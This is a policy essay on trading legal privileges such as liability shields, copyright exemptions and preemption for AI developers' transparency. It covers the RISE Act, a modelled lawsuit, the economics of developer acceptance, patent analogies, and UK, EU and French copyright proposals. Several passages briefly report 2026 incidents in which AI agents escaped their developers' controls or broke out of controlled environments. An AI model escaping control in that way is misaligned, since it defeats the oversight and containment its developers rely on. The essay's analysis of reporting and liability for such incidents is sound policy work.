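# Trading Legal Privileges for Transparency from AI Developers

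## Legal privileges, transparency obligations and the condition that links them

A government can offer AI developers a legal benefit on condition that they disclose information about their systems. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming proposed such an exchange in June 2025 with the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, which she introduced in the US Senate. The bill would protect developers from some lawsuits over mistakes their products make while a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional is using them for a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish two documents about the product, keep them current, and warn professionals of its known limits. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), lists no cosponsors and no action since the bill's introduction. Other legislators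 and officials have proposed exchanges of the same form.

### The parts of the exchange

Any such rule has five parts: a privilege, an obligation, a condition, a check on compliance and a consequence for breach.

A legal privilege is a benefit the law grants to some parties and not others, such as an exemption, an immunity or eligibility for contracts. One candidate for AI developers is a text and data mining (TDM) exception, a copyright rule that allows people to copy works for computer analysis without permission. Another is preemption, where federal law overrides state law, which would spare developers from following different rules in each state. Much of the debate concerns liability shields, which are rules that remove or reduce a developer's exposure to lawsuits.

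In return, the developer takes on a transparency obligation, a duty to publish information, open records to an auditor or regulator, or release a model. A developer keeps a conditional privilege only while it meets the stated obligation. Lawyers call the rule a safe harbor when the privilege is protection from liability or penalties. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of AI companies, applies the term to rules that can reduce or waive the penalty for a firm that finds its own violations, discloses them promptly and fixes them.

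In March 2026 the White House recommended that states not hold developers liable when third parties use their models unlawfully. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) examines this proposal. A rule in that form would be a liability shield but not a safe harbor, because it would protect developers without requiring anything in return.

Someone also has to check that the developer has met its transparency obligations. The RISE Act doesn't assign this check to any agency, so in practice a judge would review the documents only after someone had been hurt and had sued. Other proposals would have the check done beforehand. Fathom, an organization that has backed such bills in California and elsewhere, wants companies to be able to seek certification from an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that government licenses or designates to assess AI developers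 or systems. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), a certified company would gain protection from some liability.

A developer that breaches its transparency obligations usually loses the privilege, but the extent of the loss varies. It might lose protection in one lawsuit or in every lawsuit that arises during the lapse, and it might also owe a penalty. Under the RISE Act, a developer that updated its documents late would lose its immunity only for harm that the delay caused.

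The value of any such deal depends on what the developer must already disclose and what liability it already faces. If a government grants immunity in return for a document the developer already had to publish, it gains no additional transparency.

### Four protections and one lawsuit

Suppose a pharmacist follows an AI dosing tool's recommendation of ten times the correct dose, and the patient, Reyes, suffers permanent kidney damage. Her losses come to $2 million, and she sues the tool's developer for negligence.

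In the baseline case, where no one has special protection, Reyes must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and that this failure caused her injury. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) calls this a higher bar than strict liability, under which she would not need to show carelessness, and adds that norms of reasonable AI safety practice are still emerging. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that when an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may infer fault from the circumstances without looking inside the system. That kind of inference would help Reyes. If she wins, she collects $2 million.

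Under the mildest protection, a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that a certified developer took reasonable care until the other side disproves it. Reyes already had to prove carelessness, so the presumption may change less than it seems to. But she probably can no longer rely on the tenfold error alone to show that the developer was careless. She now needs specific evidence, such as an internal test in which the tool made the same mistake. Finding it makes the case longer and more expensive, but if she does, she still collects the full $2 million.

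A damages cap limits the award but does not change how fault is decided. With a cap of $500,000, Reyes would have to prove the same case and would recover only a quarter of her losses. The cap's effect depends on its size. At $50,000, her expert witnesses would cost more than she could win, and she would struggle to find a lawyer.

An affirmative defense is a ground that defeats a claim if the defendant proves it. Reyes may convince the jury that the developer was careless and still collect nothing, because the developer then proves that it published the required documents and followed the required procedures. But the burden of proof is on the developer, and Reyes can argue that a document was out of date or that the test it describes never took place. A developer might reasonably prefer a low cap on damages to a defense with demanding terms, so the ranking of these two privileges can change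 depending on how they are drafted.

Immunity is the strongest protection because it bars the claim altogether. It often does so before the two sides exchange evidence, in which case nobody outside the company sees the internal tests. Reyes can still sue the pharmacist, which Lummis's office presents as the right result. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the senator describes licensed professionals as "ultimately responsible for the advice and decisions they make" and denies that the RISE Act gives AI blanket immunity. The bill would still leave developers open to suits over recklessness or willful misconduct.

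When an immunity carries conditions, the court has to decide whether the developer met them before it can dismiss Reyes's case. If the two sides dispute the facts, they may need to exchange evidence after all, and the immunity is then much like an affirmative defense. The name a bill gives to its protection is therefore a poor guide to how strong the protection is.

Some people instead want to increase developers' default liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has written a model bill that would impose strict liability on developers of the most capable ("frontier") models. The institute argues that the industry could cause a mass catastrophe yet faces "almost none of the accountability" that society expects of far less dangerous activities. Its proposal is an argument against liability shields, but if a state adopted strict liability,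 an exemption from it would be worth far more to developers than an exemption from negligence suits is now, so the state could ask for far more in return.

### What each obligation reveals, and to whom

Publishing a summary is among the least demanding transparency obligations. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. A journalist or legislator can use the summary to learn what broad kinds of material went into a model, but a novelist usually can't use it to find out whether the developer copied her book.

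The RISE Act requires two detailed documents, a model card and a model specification. A model card is a public document describing a model's training data, tests, intended uses and limits. A model specification consists of the instructions and guiding documents that set how a model is meant to behave. The bill defines the specification broadly, to include the system prompt (text the model receives before the user's first question and that the user normally doesn't see), any "constitution" the developer uses in training, and the rubrics for human raters whose feedback shapes the model. A hospital could use these documents to decide which tool suits which task. Researchers could test whether the model behaves as its specification prescribes, and competitors could adopt whatever works.

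Reyes's lawyer could use them too. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, has observed that such information can make it easier to bring cases, though it can also help a defendant show that it followed a defensible process. If the protection is only a presumption or a generous cap, a developer that publishes a frank account of its product's failures provides evidence to people who may sue it, so it has a reason to be vague.

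A confidential audit can reveal more, but to fewer people. Depending on its terms, an auditor might read internal test results, question staff and examine unreleased models. The findings go to the company, and perhaps to a regulator or certifying body, which can act on them. Everyone else may see only a certificate, or nothing, and has to trust the auditor.

Model release means publishing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so that others can run and modify it. Release reveals the most in the sense that anyone with the hardware and skill can test the model directly, without relying on the developer's description or an auditor's word. But the weights don't include a list of training data or a record of the developer's safety tests, and a physician choosing a diagnostic tool would learn more from a good model card. The developer also can't take the weights back once they have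 been downloaded, no matter who has them.

### Mandates, subsidies and pledges

A mandate is an obligation that applies whether or not the developer receives anything in return. California, New York and Illinois have enacted mandates for frontier developers that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the three laws. Unlike a mandate, a trade can be declined, and a developer with something to hide has the strongest reason to decline it.

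Some proposals are hard to classify. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combines federal duties on transparency and incident reporting with a three-year preemption of state laws, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. The industry would get both a benefit and duties, but this is a bargain among legislators that no individual company can accept or refuse. The duties would be a mandate, with preemption added to make them more acceptable, unless a company that broke the federal rules also lost its own protection from state law.

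A subsidy uses public money to pay for disclosure. A legal privilege also costs someone money, though it can look cheaper because it doesn't appear in a budget. Reyes would pay for a liability shield, and authors would pay for a copyright exemption, at least if developers would otherwise have bought licenses.

A voluntary pledge carries no legal benefit or penalty. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls, which Duball covers in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which called the accord "nonbinding". The accord has still had some effect. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that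 in December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. A company that misses those dates may be embarrassed, but it loses no legal right.

Supporters of mandates point to the record of such promises. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly includes a finding that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, but not all had reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. After AI agents escaped their developers' controls in 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, also called voluntary reports insufficient and asked for mandatory incident reporting.

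### The patent bargain and the appeal of trades

Patents are the oldest example of trading a legal privilege for transparency. An inventor receives exclusive rights for a limited time, generally 20 years from filing, and in return publishes a technical description of the invention. The US Supreme Court has called this disclosure the "quid pro quo" for the right to exclude others, as the economists Furman, Nagler and Watzinger note in a VoxEU column. An examiner checks the description before granting the patent, and a court can later invalidate the patent if the description would not enable a skilled person to make the invention.

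An inventor can also refuse the deal and keep the invention secret, and this is one reason for skepticism about it. If published descriptions really helped competitors, critics argue, patent lawyers would be steering their clients toward secrecy. The critics add that skilled drafters can obscure the important details, and that many inventors avoid reading patents at all, because a company that knowingly infringes one risks triple damages. (The three economists' own study, of libraries that gave inventors access to patents, found that disclosure did help later invention.)

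The analogy between patents and AI is loose in one respect, because a patent's description covers the same invention as the exclusive right, whereas an AI developer might publish its safety tests in return for permission to copy books. Nothing in that exchange ensures that the disclosure and the permission are of similar value, or even that they concern the same people.

Governments find trades attractive mostly because mandates are hard to pass. California's 2025 safety law, a mandate, lost some of its safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them (Winshell, 2025, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*). A trade can win the same industry's support. OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit lawsuits against developers over catastrophic harm. To qualify, a developer would need to have published safety and transparency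 reports and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*).

A government may also have the power to punish and still lack the information it needs to use that power. In 2026 AI companies disclosed a series of incidents in which their agents broke out of controlled environments. The disclosures often came weeks or months late, and some came only after independent researchers had found the incident (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). In October the White House's AI task force warned developers to report such incidents or face unspecified consequences. By mid-November its officials were urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months or longer, in the hope that companies would come forward, according to an unnamed official cited by the Chinese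 financial site 金融界 in *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026). The official said the old enforcement thresholds might be discouraging companies from sharing information.

Whether these trades are worth making depends on whether the disclosures are useful and whether conditional protections change developers' conduct. A document can satisfy a statute without telling physicians, regulators or researchers anything useful, which is roughly critics' complaint about patents. A developer might receive its privilege for publishing what it would have published anyway. It might also take less care once it has less to fear from lawsuits. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence law can push AI companies toward stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security, and a liability shield would remove some of that pressure.

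## When a developer accepts the trade and when the public gains

A developer will accept a liability shield in return for disclosure if the shield saves it more than the disclosure costs, that is, if

s × p × D > c + r + e

On the left, p is the chance that someone brings a successful claim against the developer, D is the damages it would then owe, and s is the share of those damages that the shield removes. On the right, c is the cost of preparing the disclosure, r is the profit lost to rivals who learn from it, and e is the developer's added exposure from publishing evidence against itself.

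Take some invented numbers for illustration. A developer has a 2% chance of losing a $5 billion claim, and a shield would remove 80% of the damages, so the shield saves it $80 million on average. If the documents cost $5 million to prepare, rivals' gains cost it $40 million and the added exposure comes to $10 million, it pays $55 million for an $80 million benefit and accepts. If the documents would also give away a valuable training technique, so that r is $100 million, the cost is $115 million and it declines. (These are averages. A company that feared a ruinous verdict would pay somewhat more for protection.)

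The exposure term, e, depends on the size of the shield. It could be $10 million because the documents raise the chance of a successful claim from 2% to 3% and the developer still owes 20% of the $5 billion when it loses. If legislators cut the shield from 80% to 30%, the developer owes $3.5 billion when it loses, so e rises to $35 million while the saving falls to $30 million. On these assumptions, the developer accepts the trade only if the shield removes at least about 63% of damages. A sponsor who reduces the shield to win over opponents may end up with a law that no developer uses.

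For other privileges, only the left side changes. With a copyright exemption, the left side becomes the license fees and damages the developer avoids. These can be large, as Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in *Bartz v. Anthropic* suggests.

### What the public gives up

The public gains if the information it gets only through the trade is worth more than the harm from weaker deterrence plus the losses that victims now bear themselves.

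In the example, victims lose the $80 million that the developer saves, but recover $10 million of it using evidence from the published documents. Suppose the developer also takes less care because it has less to fear, and this causes another $30 million of harm that nobody compensates. The disclosure must then be worth more than $100 million for the public to gain.

For a liability shield, it seems better to count the full amount, including the $70 million that moves from victims to the developer's shareholders, because Reyes, the patient with kidney damage, is no better off when those shareholders are richer. An economist might object that this transfer is not a loss to society, so the disclosure needs to cover only the extra accidents and the cost of the documents, or about $35 million. A disclosure worth $60 million would pass the economist's test but would fall short if the transfer is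 counted.

Supporters of shields would add that if fear of mistaken verdicts keeps a useful diagnostic tool off the market, a shield has some value even without any disclosure. Schwartzstein and Shleifer, two Harvard economists, model courts and regulators that both make mistakes when they judge whether a firm should have taken more precautions. They find that it may be efficient for regulation to displace lawsuits when an activity's returns to society exceed the harm expected from too few precautions. But this is an argument for the shield alone, and it assumes that a regulator takes over from the courts.

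The developer has no reason to consider what the information is worth to anyone else, so its acceptance of the trade is no evidence that the public gains.

### Which developers take the deal

The developers below differ from the original example in one respect each. The shield still removes 80% of a $5 billion claim.

| Developer | Chance of a successful claim | Saving from the shield | Cost of disclosure | Decision |
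|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2% | $80 million | $55 million | Accepts |
| More valuable secrets | 2% | $80 million | $115 million | Declines |
| More careful | 0.5% | $20 million | $55 million | Declines |
| Less careful | 4% | $160 million | $55 million | Accepts |

The shield is worth eight times as much to the careless developer as to the careful one, so the offer attracts the firms that most need the threat of lawsuits. The public may also have the most to learn from those firms, provided their documents are honest. A careless developer's records probably contain more that a plaintiff could use, which would raise its cost of disclosure and narrow the gap between the two developers. Legislators can narrow the gap further by denying protection for the worst conduct. The safe harbors that *Frontier AI Auditing* describes, for example, exclude certain serious or bad-faith cases.

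A developer with valuable secrets is harder to attract. In the example, even full immunity would not be enough. It would save the developer $100 million and remove the added exposure, but the developer would still lose $105 million to rivals and paperwork.

*Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) analyzes the same problem for patents. In the model, a firm has found a cheaper way to make a product, and its one competitor does not know how much cheaper. The firm chooses whether to patent the method and how much of it to reveal. Revealing more convinces the competitor that the firm's costs are low, so the competitor produces less. But the competitor can copy whatever the firm reveals, at the risk of paying damages if the method is patented.

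A firm patents small inventions and reveals them in full, because copying them would save a competitor too little to be worth the risk of damages. It also patents medium-sized inventions but reveals only part of each. The competitor copies that part, and the damages it expects to pay work like a license fee. If expected damages equal 20% of the competitor's revenue, then for each further dollar the firm cuts from its unit cost, it reveals only enough to save the competitor 40 cents. The firm does not patent the largest inventions and relies mainly on secrecy, but only when legal protection is weak, with expected damages below a third of the competitor's revenue, and the old technology is costly enough.

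Anton and Yao give the example of Ford, which from 1913 to 1915 let journalists write at length about its unpatented assembly line. One series of articles became a 440-page book but left out some of what a competitor needed to make the system work. Anton and Yao suggest that Ford may have wanted competitors to see how low its costs were. AI developers may publish impressive but incomplete technical reports for similar reasons, without any legal reward.

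The model has only two firms, and the competitor does no research of its own. Unlike a patent, a liability shield also doesn't stop rivals from using what they read in a model card. AI developers should therefore have a stronger incentive to keep information secret. A confidential audit would weaken that incentive, since r is small if rivals never see the findings.

A program could have many participants and still miss most of the valuable information. *Private and social functions of patents* (Gambardella, 2023) reviews a survey of 772 German patents renewed to full term, in which five patents accounted for 54% of the total value. If the value of AI developers' secrets is as concentrated, missing two or three companies could matter more than enrolling fifty others. However, the survey measured what patents were worth to their owners, and a document worth little to rivals could be very useful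 to a hospital.

A further problem is that a statute offers every inventor the same terms. *The contract theory of patents* (Denicolò and Franzoni, 2003) examines this problem by treating a patent as a contract between the inventor and society. To isolate the value of disclosure, it assumes that inventions come about by luck, so patents are not needed to encourage research. A longer patent term then persuades more inventors to disclose, and the best term balances this gain against the longer monopoly given to inventors who would have patented anyway because others could easily duplicate their work.

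A statutory shield has the same defect. A developer whose disclosure would cost $10 million gets the same $80 million benefit as one whose disclosure would cost $79 million. Strengthening the shield to recruit one more developer also gives more to all the others. Regulators could negotiate separate terms with each company, but they would have to estimate each company's costs, which the company has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

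### How the baseline changes the price

A liability shield is worth little where liability is already weak. If the chance of a successful claim in the original example were 1% instead of 2%, the shield would save the developer only $40 million, so the developer would decline the trade.

The same is true of a developer that could not pay the damages it owed. A startup with $200 million in assets can lose at most $200 million, however much harm it causes. If it owed $5 billion, a shield that removed 80% of the damages would still leave it owing $1 billion, so it would lose everything either way. With a 2% chance of a successful claim, even full immunity would save it only $4 million on average, less than the $5 million it would spend on the documents. So the trade appeals mostly to large companies, even though a small one might release an equally dangerous product.

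A new disclosure mandate reduces what the public gains from the trade. Suppose full disclosure is worth $150 million to the public, which gives up $100 million in return. If the state then requires all developers to publish material that accounts for $100 million of that value, the trade yields only $50 million of new information, while victims lose as much as before. The state laws that already require frontier developers to publish safety information have this effect on any shield offered for similar documents. The developer also gives up less by accepting the trade, because it must publish most of the material anyway. It should therefore accept a smaller shield, and legislators who keep the old one give away more than they need to.

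One reason for a government to buy information it could demand is that a developer can avoid learning things it would have to publish. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, note that mandatory disclosure is better for consumers if firms' knowledge is fixed. But firms investigate their products more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can stay silent about bad results, and this can make the voluntary rule better overall. The same holds when firms are liable for negligence. Under strict liability the two rules are equivalent, since a firm pays for the harm either way.

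A trade avoids this problem only if it is well drafted. If a developer can qualify by publishing whatever tests it has run, it can run very few and still qualify. If the trade instead requires the results of named tests, the developer has a reason to run them. A mandate could also name the tests, so this argument favors a trade only where the legislature cannot specify them or cannot pass the mandate.

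Private deals could also make a government's offer unnecessary. *Innovation, Duplication, and the Contract Theory of Patents* (Denicolò and Franzoni, 2008) shows that secrecy can reward inventors more efficiently than patents do if inventors license their secrets to would-be duplicators and keep the savings. The paper concludes that such licensing is limited in practice, which favors patents. For AI, the equivalent question is how much safety information developers already share under contract with each other or with large customers. Such sharing may not inform the wider public, but it reduces what a trade would add for the companies involved.

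### Keeping developers careful

A government can reward disclosure without weakening deterrence by setting the right penalty for people who report their own violations. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) show how in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. If a violator has a 10% chance of being caught and would then pay $10 million, its expected penalty is $1 million. It will therefore report itself if doing so costs $1 million or less. At exactly $1 million, breaking the rule is as costly as before, and the government no longer has to investigate those who come forward. Early reports can also limit the damage, as with a toxic spill.

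If the government waives the whole penalty for those who report their own violations, anyone willing to report can commit a violation for free. By this reasoning, a damages cap is safer than immunity, because the developer still pays something. The size of the discount should also depend on how likely the government was to find out. Kaplow and Shavell argue for a large discount when investigators have little evidence and a small one when they have a lot. The relief for AI incidents that White House officials proposed in November 2026 would give up little deterrence for incidents no one would have discovered, but much more for those that outside researchers were about to find.

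Some violators stay silent even under a generous rule. Kaplow and Shavell mention people who underestimate their chance of being caught, people who know that detection is unlikely in their case, and firms that do not realize they have broken a rule. For example, a developer that has not noticed an agent's escape cannot report it.

Their result applies less well to most AI liability shields. A self-reporting rule reduces the penalty for the act the firm reports, whereas an AI shield usually covers harm that has not happened yet, in return for documents that may not mention the fault behind it. Something else then has to keep the developer careful, most obviously regulation.

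*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) compares the two. Ideally, a firm would minimize x + a(x) × h, where x is its spending on care, a(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm. Under liability, it instead minimizes x + a(x) × q × min(h, y), where q is the chance that a victim sues and y is the firm's assets. If victims might not sue, or if the harm might exceed the firm's assets, the firm spends too little on care. A regulator can require care directly but does not know how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard for all, which is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous.

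The best policy depends on how often victims sue and whether firms can pay. If victims always sue and firms can always pay, liability alone works best. If suits are very rare or firms have few assets, regulation alone is best because liability adds nothing. In between, Shavell recommends using both and setting the regulatory standard lower than it would be under regulation alone, because liability leads the more dangerous firms to take more care than the standard requires.

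For a firm that can pay in full, a shield that removes 80% of damages has the same effect as an 80% cut in the chance of a suit. A developer that could cause $5 billion of harm then behaves, at best, as though the harm were $1 billion. In Shavell's model, the regulator would often have to raise its standard to compensate. A trade that secures only documents does not raise any standard, because a developer can publish a model card full of poor test results and still keep its shield. The best argument for such a trade is that disclosure gives the regulator information it lacks, which it could use to set stricter rules for the more dangerous developers. This helps only if some agency has the power to set those rules, and the RISE Act, for one, does not give an agency that role.

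*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm can pay for the harm, whether it might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. AI developers generally know more about their frontier models than officials do, which favors liability. But a catastrophe could exceed any company's assets, and victims may struggle to trace a harm to one model, which favors regulation. Shavell (2012) finds that negligence law has a cost advantage because courts examine a firm's conduct only after harm occurs, while regulators must check firms whether or not anything has gone wrong. A liability shield gives up this relatively cheap and detailed scrutiny.

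It is uncertain how much less care developers would take under a liability shield. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models AI providers and the companies that build on their systems. In the model, liability gives both groups more reason to invest in safety, but it also lowers their profits and so limits what they can invest. In one case, the provider passes the whole cost of liability on through higher access fees, and safety investment does not change. A shield would then mostly make access cheaper. Developers could cite this result, but it depends on the form of the safety costs, and the model does not estimate how common this case is.

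*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes an insurance system for AI agents, supports clearer liability statutes but warns against granting blanket immunity in exchange for certification, because that could replace liability insurance with something cruder. Certification is cruder because it treats all developers who pass alike, while an insurer can charge riskier ones more.

### Whether transparency lowers liability by itself

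If publishing safety information made a careful developer less likely to lose in court, e would be negative and the developer might publish without any reward. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) make roughly this argument in *Catastrophic Liability*. They use examples from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that transparency reduces liability for responsible developers.

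The nuclear example includes the most direct support. Research with judges, attorneys and insurers found that thorough records of good governance can reduce an operator's liability and improve its access to insurance. But the Price-Anderson Act also caps US nuclear operators' liability. That cap is a legal privilege, so the nuclear example cannot show what transparency achieves alone. In aviation, developers document their software under strict standards and regulators audit the records. In cybersecurity, companies get time to fix a flaw before the public learns of it. Disclosure is controlled in both fields, and outsiders see the material late or not at all.

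The healthcare example, by contrast, seems to give a developer a reason to refuse the trade. When patients are harmed in care that involved AI, they often cannot show whether the physician or the software was at fault. This protects the software's developer, and better documentation would remove some of that protection.

Kierans and colleagues themselves explain how disclosure can hurt a developer. US courts may treat a voluntary standard as evidence of what reasonable care requires, especially if a company has publicly committed to it. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat operator negligent for not carrying a working radio receiver, even though most operators did not carry one. Federal risk guidance calls for a plan to halt dangerous AI development. If a company promises to follow that guidance but writes no plan, plaintiffs can argue that it failed to take reasonable care. *Operational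 Agency* (2026), a paper on fault in AI systems, describes a developer that ignores warning signs in its own records as arguably in a worse position than the tugboat operator, who never had the information.

Companies' behavior also suggests that many expect disclosure to hurt them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites evidence from cyber insurance that firms hide forensic findings to avoid creating proof of negligence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), an account of an expert workshop, records a similar concern that, without legal protection, those who find a risk before they have a fix may have strong reasons to conceal it. Neither source measures how often AI developers hide what they find.

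The claim is probably true of developers that find problems, fix them and can prove it. But even a careful developer releases products with some known faults, and a jury may judge that decision harshly after an accident. Much of the legal benefit also comes from keeping good records rather than publishing them. A developer that keeps its records private and produces them if sued gets most of the defense without revealing its faults to other potential plaintiffs.

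## Copyright exemptions for training in return for data disclosure

Unlike a liability shield, which covers claims over what a model does, a copyright exemption covers claims over the copying involved in building it. The developer, or whoever compiles its dataset, copies text and images when downloading them and again when cleaning and reformatting them. During training, the model repeatedly predicts missing words or pixels, and software adjusts its weights after each attempt. The finished weights don't normally store each work, though a model can memorize a text that appears many times in the data. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that anyone who copies works in the UK to train a model needs a license unless an exception applies.

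Authors have more trouble challenging the finished model in court. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, an English court held that a model trained abroad could be an infringing copy, but it found no evidence that Stability's image model contained Getty's pictures. The ruling was under appeal in March 2026. A Munich court reached the opposite result in a case about song lyrics, because OpenAI's model had reproduced them.

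The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* is a rough guide to what permission to copy is worth. Anthropic, which had downloaded books from two pirate libraries, agreed to pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 each. That is four times the usual statutory minimum of $750, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Statutory damages can reach $150,000 per work, so the theoretical maximum was over $72 billion. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) relays an estimate that rights holders will receive $3,127 per claimed work after fees, slightly more than $3,000 because about 9% of the works went unclaimed.

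As a price for training rights, $3,000 per book is probably too high. Judge William Alsup had already ruled that training on the books was lawful, so Anthropic was mainly paying for the way it acquired them. He also accepted its practice of buying printed books and scanning them. At $20 a copy, the same number of books would cost less than $10 million. On the other hand, the settlement gave Anthropic no future rights, whereas a statutory exemption would also cover later models. Authors released claims over past copying for training, but kept any claims over the model's outputs and over conduct from August 25, 2025 onward.

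### The British proposal

In December 2024 the UK government consulted on four options: leave copyright law unchanged, require a license for training in every case, create a broad text and data mining (TDM) exception, or create a TDM exception with an opt-out for rights holders and transparency measures for developers. The government preferred the last option, which would have let developers copy any work they had lawful access to, for any purpose, unless the owner had reserved its rights in a form that software can read.

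This scheme tied the legal privilege to transparency less closely than the RISE Act did. The copyright exception depended on lawful access and respect for opt-outs, while transparency was an accompanying measure. As the government described the scheme, a developer that described its training data poorly might have broken the transparency duty without losing its permission to copy.

Only 3% of respondents supported the proposal. 81% wanted licenses to be required in all cases, 10% preferred the existing law, and the broad exception without an opt-out came last. Most of the 11,520 responses came from the creative industries and their supporters, and many repeated template letters, so these figures don't measure public opinion. But developers also disliked the proposal.

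Creators argued that opting out would be impractical. An illustrator's drawings may appear on hundreds of websites that she doesn't control, and she may not have time to find them all. The Creators' Rights Alliance called the task "impossible" for large volumes of work. UK Music objected to both the paperwork and the principle of opting out, arguing that developers must obtain consent and never assume it. Rights holders also feared that they could not sell licenses while developers had free access to similar material.

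Several developers, by contrast, predicted that opting out would become so easy that the exception would leave them with little material worth using. OpenAI worried that it would have to check for new reservations before each training run, then remove works and retrain. OpenAI and some other large developers asked for the broad exception instead.

The two predictions can't both be right, but the uncertainty made the deal unattractive to each side. If most owners opted out, developers would accept new transparency duties for a nearly worthless privilege. If few did, authors would lose license fees in return for learning who had copied their work. The government said it could not forecast how many would opt out.

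Britain's offer also had little value for the largest companies. Copyright law applies where the copying takes place, and these companies told the government that they train their main models outside the UK, usually in the United States. After *Getty*, they can probably offer those models in Britain as long as the weights contain no copies of copyrighted works. Singapore allows commercial training on lawfully accessed works with no opt-out, and Japan has a somewhat narrower exception. As the government describes them, neither exception requires disclosure. The developers most likely to accept Britain's terms were therefore startups that adapt other companies' models and can't easily move their work abroad.

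Most respondents wanted developers to disclose their training data but did not want the copyright exemption. The creative industries wanted disclosure to be mandatory, because knowing what developers had copied would help them enforce their existing rights. Technology companies supported disclosure if it was high-level and led by industry.

In March 2026 the UK Government announced that it no longer preferred the opt-out exception. It also decided not to pursue the broad exception or apply British copyright law to models trained abroad, partly because doing so might lead some developers to withdraw their products. It has introduced neither the opt-out exception nor a disclosure requirement, but it plans to gather more evidence and work with industry on best practice for disclosing training data, which could inform later legislation. A narrower exception is still possible for scientific research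 or for uses such as detecting harmful content online, and it might exclude models that generate works competing with the originals.

### The EU's opt-out

The European Union adopted similar exceptions for text and data mining in 2019, one for scientific research and another for any purpose, including commercial training. Both require lawful access. Rights holders can opt out of the general exception, and for works online they must do so in machine-readable form. Courts in Hamburg have found that the general exception covers the copies that LAION, a nonprofit, made while assembling a dataset of image links and captions for AI training. The EU's highest court has yet to settle several questions about the exception's scope.

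The opt-out is a condition on a legal privilege, but a rights holder usually can't tell whether a developer has met it. Even if a novelist's publisher blocks AI crawlers from its website, a developer may still get the novel from a pirate site or a dataset someone else compiled. This has happened on a large scale. The Pile, a widely used collection of training text, included Books3, a set of pirated books. To prove a breach, the novelist would need to know that her book was in the training data, where that copy came from and whether her opt-out was in place when the developer obtained it.

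An author can't reliably learn whether a model was trained on her book by questioning it. The model may recite a passage it learned from reviews that quote the book, or it may recite nothing even though it trained on the whole book. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but the summary doesn't list individual books.

To make the opt-out enforceable, a disclosure would have to record the source and date of each copy as well as the work's title. The date matters because lawyers still dispute whether an owner can opt out after a developer has copied the work. Developers want an opt-out to count only if it was in place when they collected the data, whereas many rights holders want it to apply to every copy, whenever and wherever someone made it.

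### Presuming that developers used a work

France is considering a rule that would make it risky for a developer to keep poor records or stay silent about its data. Under a bill from Senator Laure Darcos, a court in a civil case would presume that an AI provider had used a protected work if evidence from the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. The provider could rebut the presumption by proving that it had not used the work. The bill would change the rules of evidence without creating a new property right, as Dreyfus' *How could the presumption of use of cultural content by AI providers* (2026) points out.

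The presumption would take away an advantage developers now get from secrecy, rather than give them a privilege for disclosing their data. To rebut it, a developer would need good records, and the British Copyright Council's *Rightsholders gain a significantly stronger litigation position* expects developers to need full traceability for their datasets. But developers could keep those records private until someone sued, so the rule might produce better evidence in court without the public learning much more about training data.

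The main objection is that the developer would have to prove a negative. An opinion piece, Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), calls this impossible and warns of a wave of lawsuits. The objection seems too strong for a developer that has kept its dataset, because it can search for the disputed work. It is better for a startup that builds on somebody else's model. The bill covers providers of AI systems as well as models, and the startup may never have seen the original data. Technology companies also warn that some models could leave France, though they name no examples, as Boero (2026) notes in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?*

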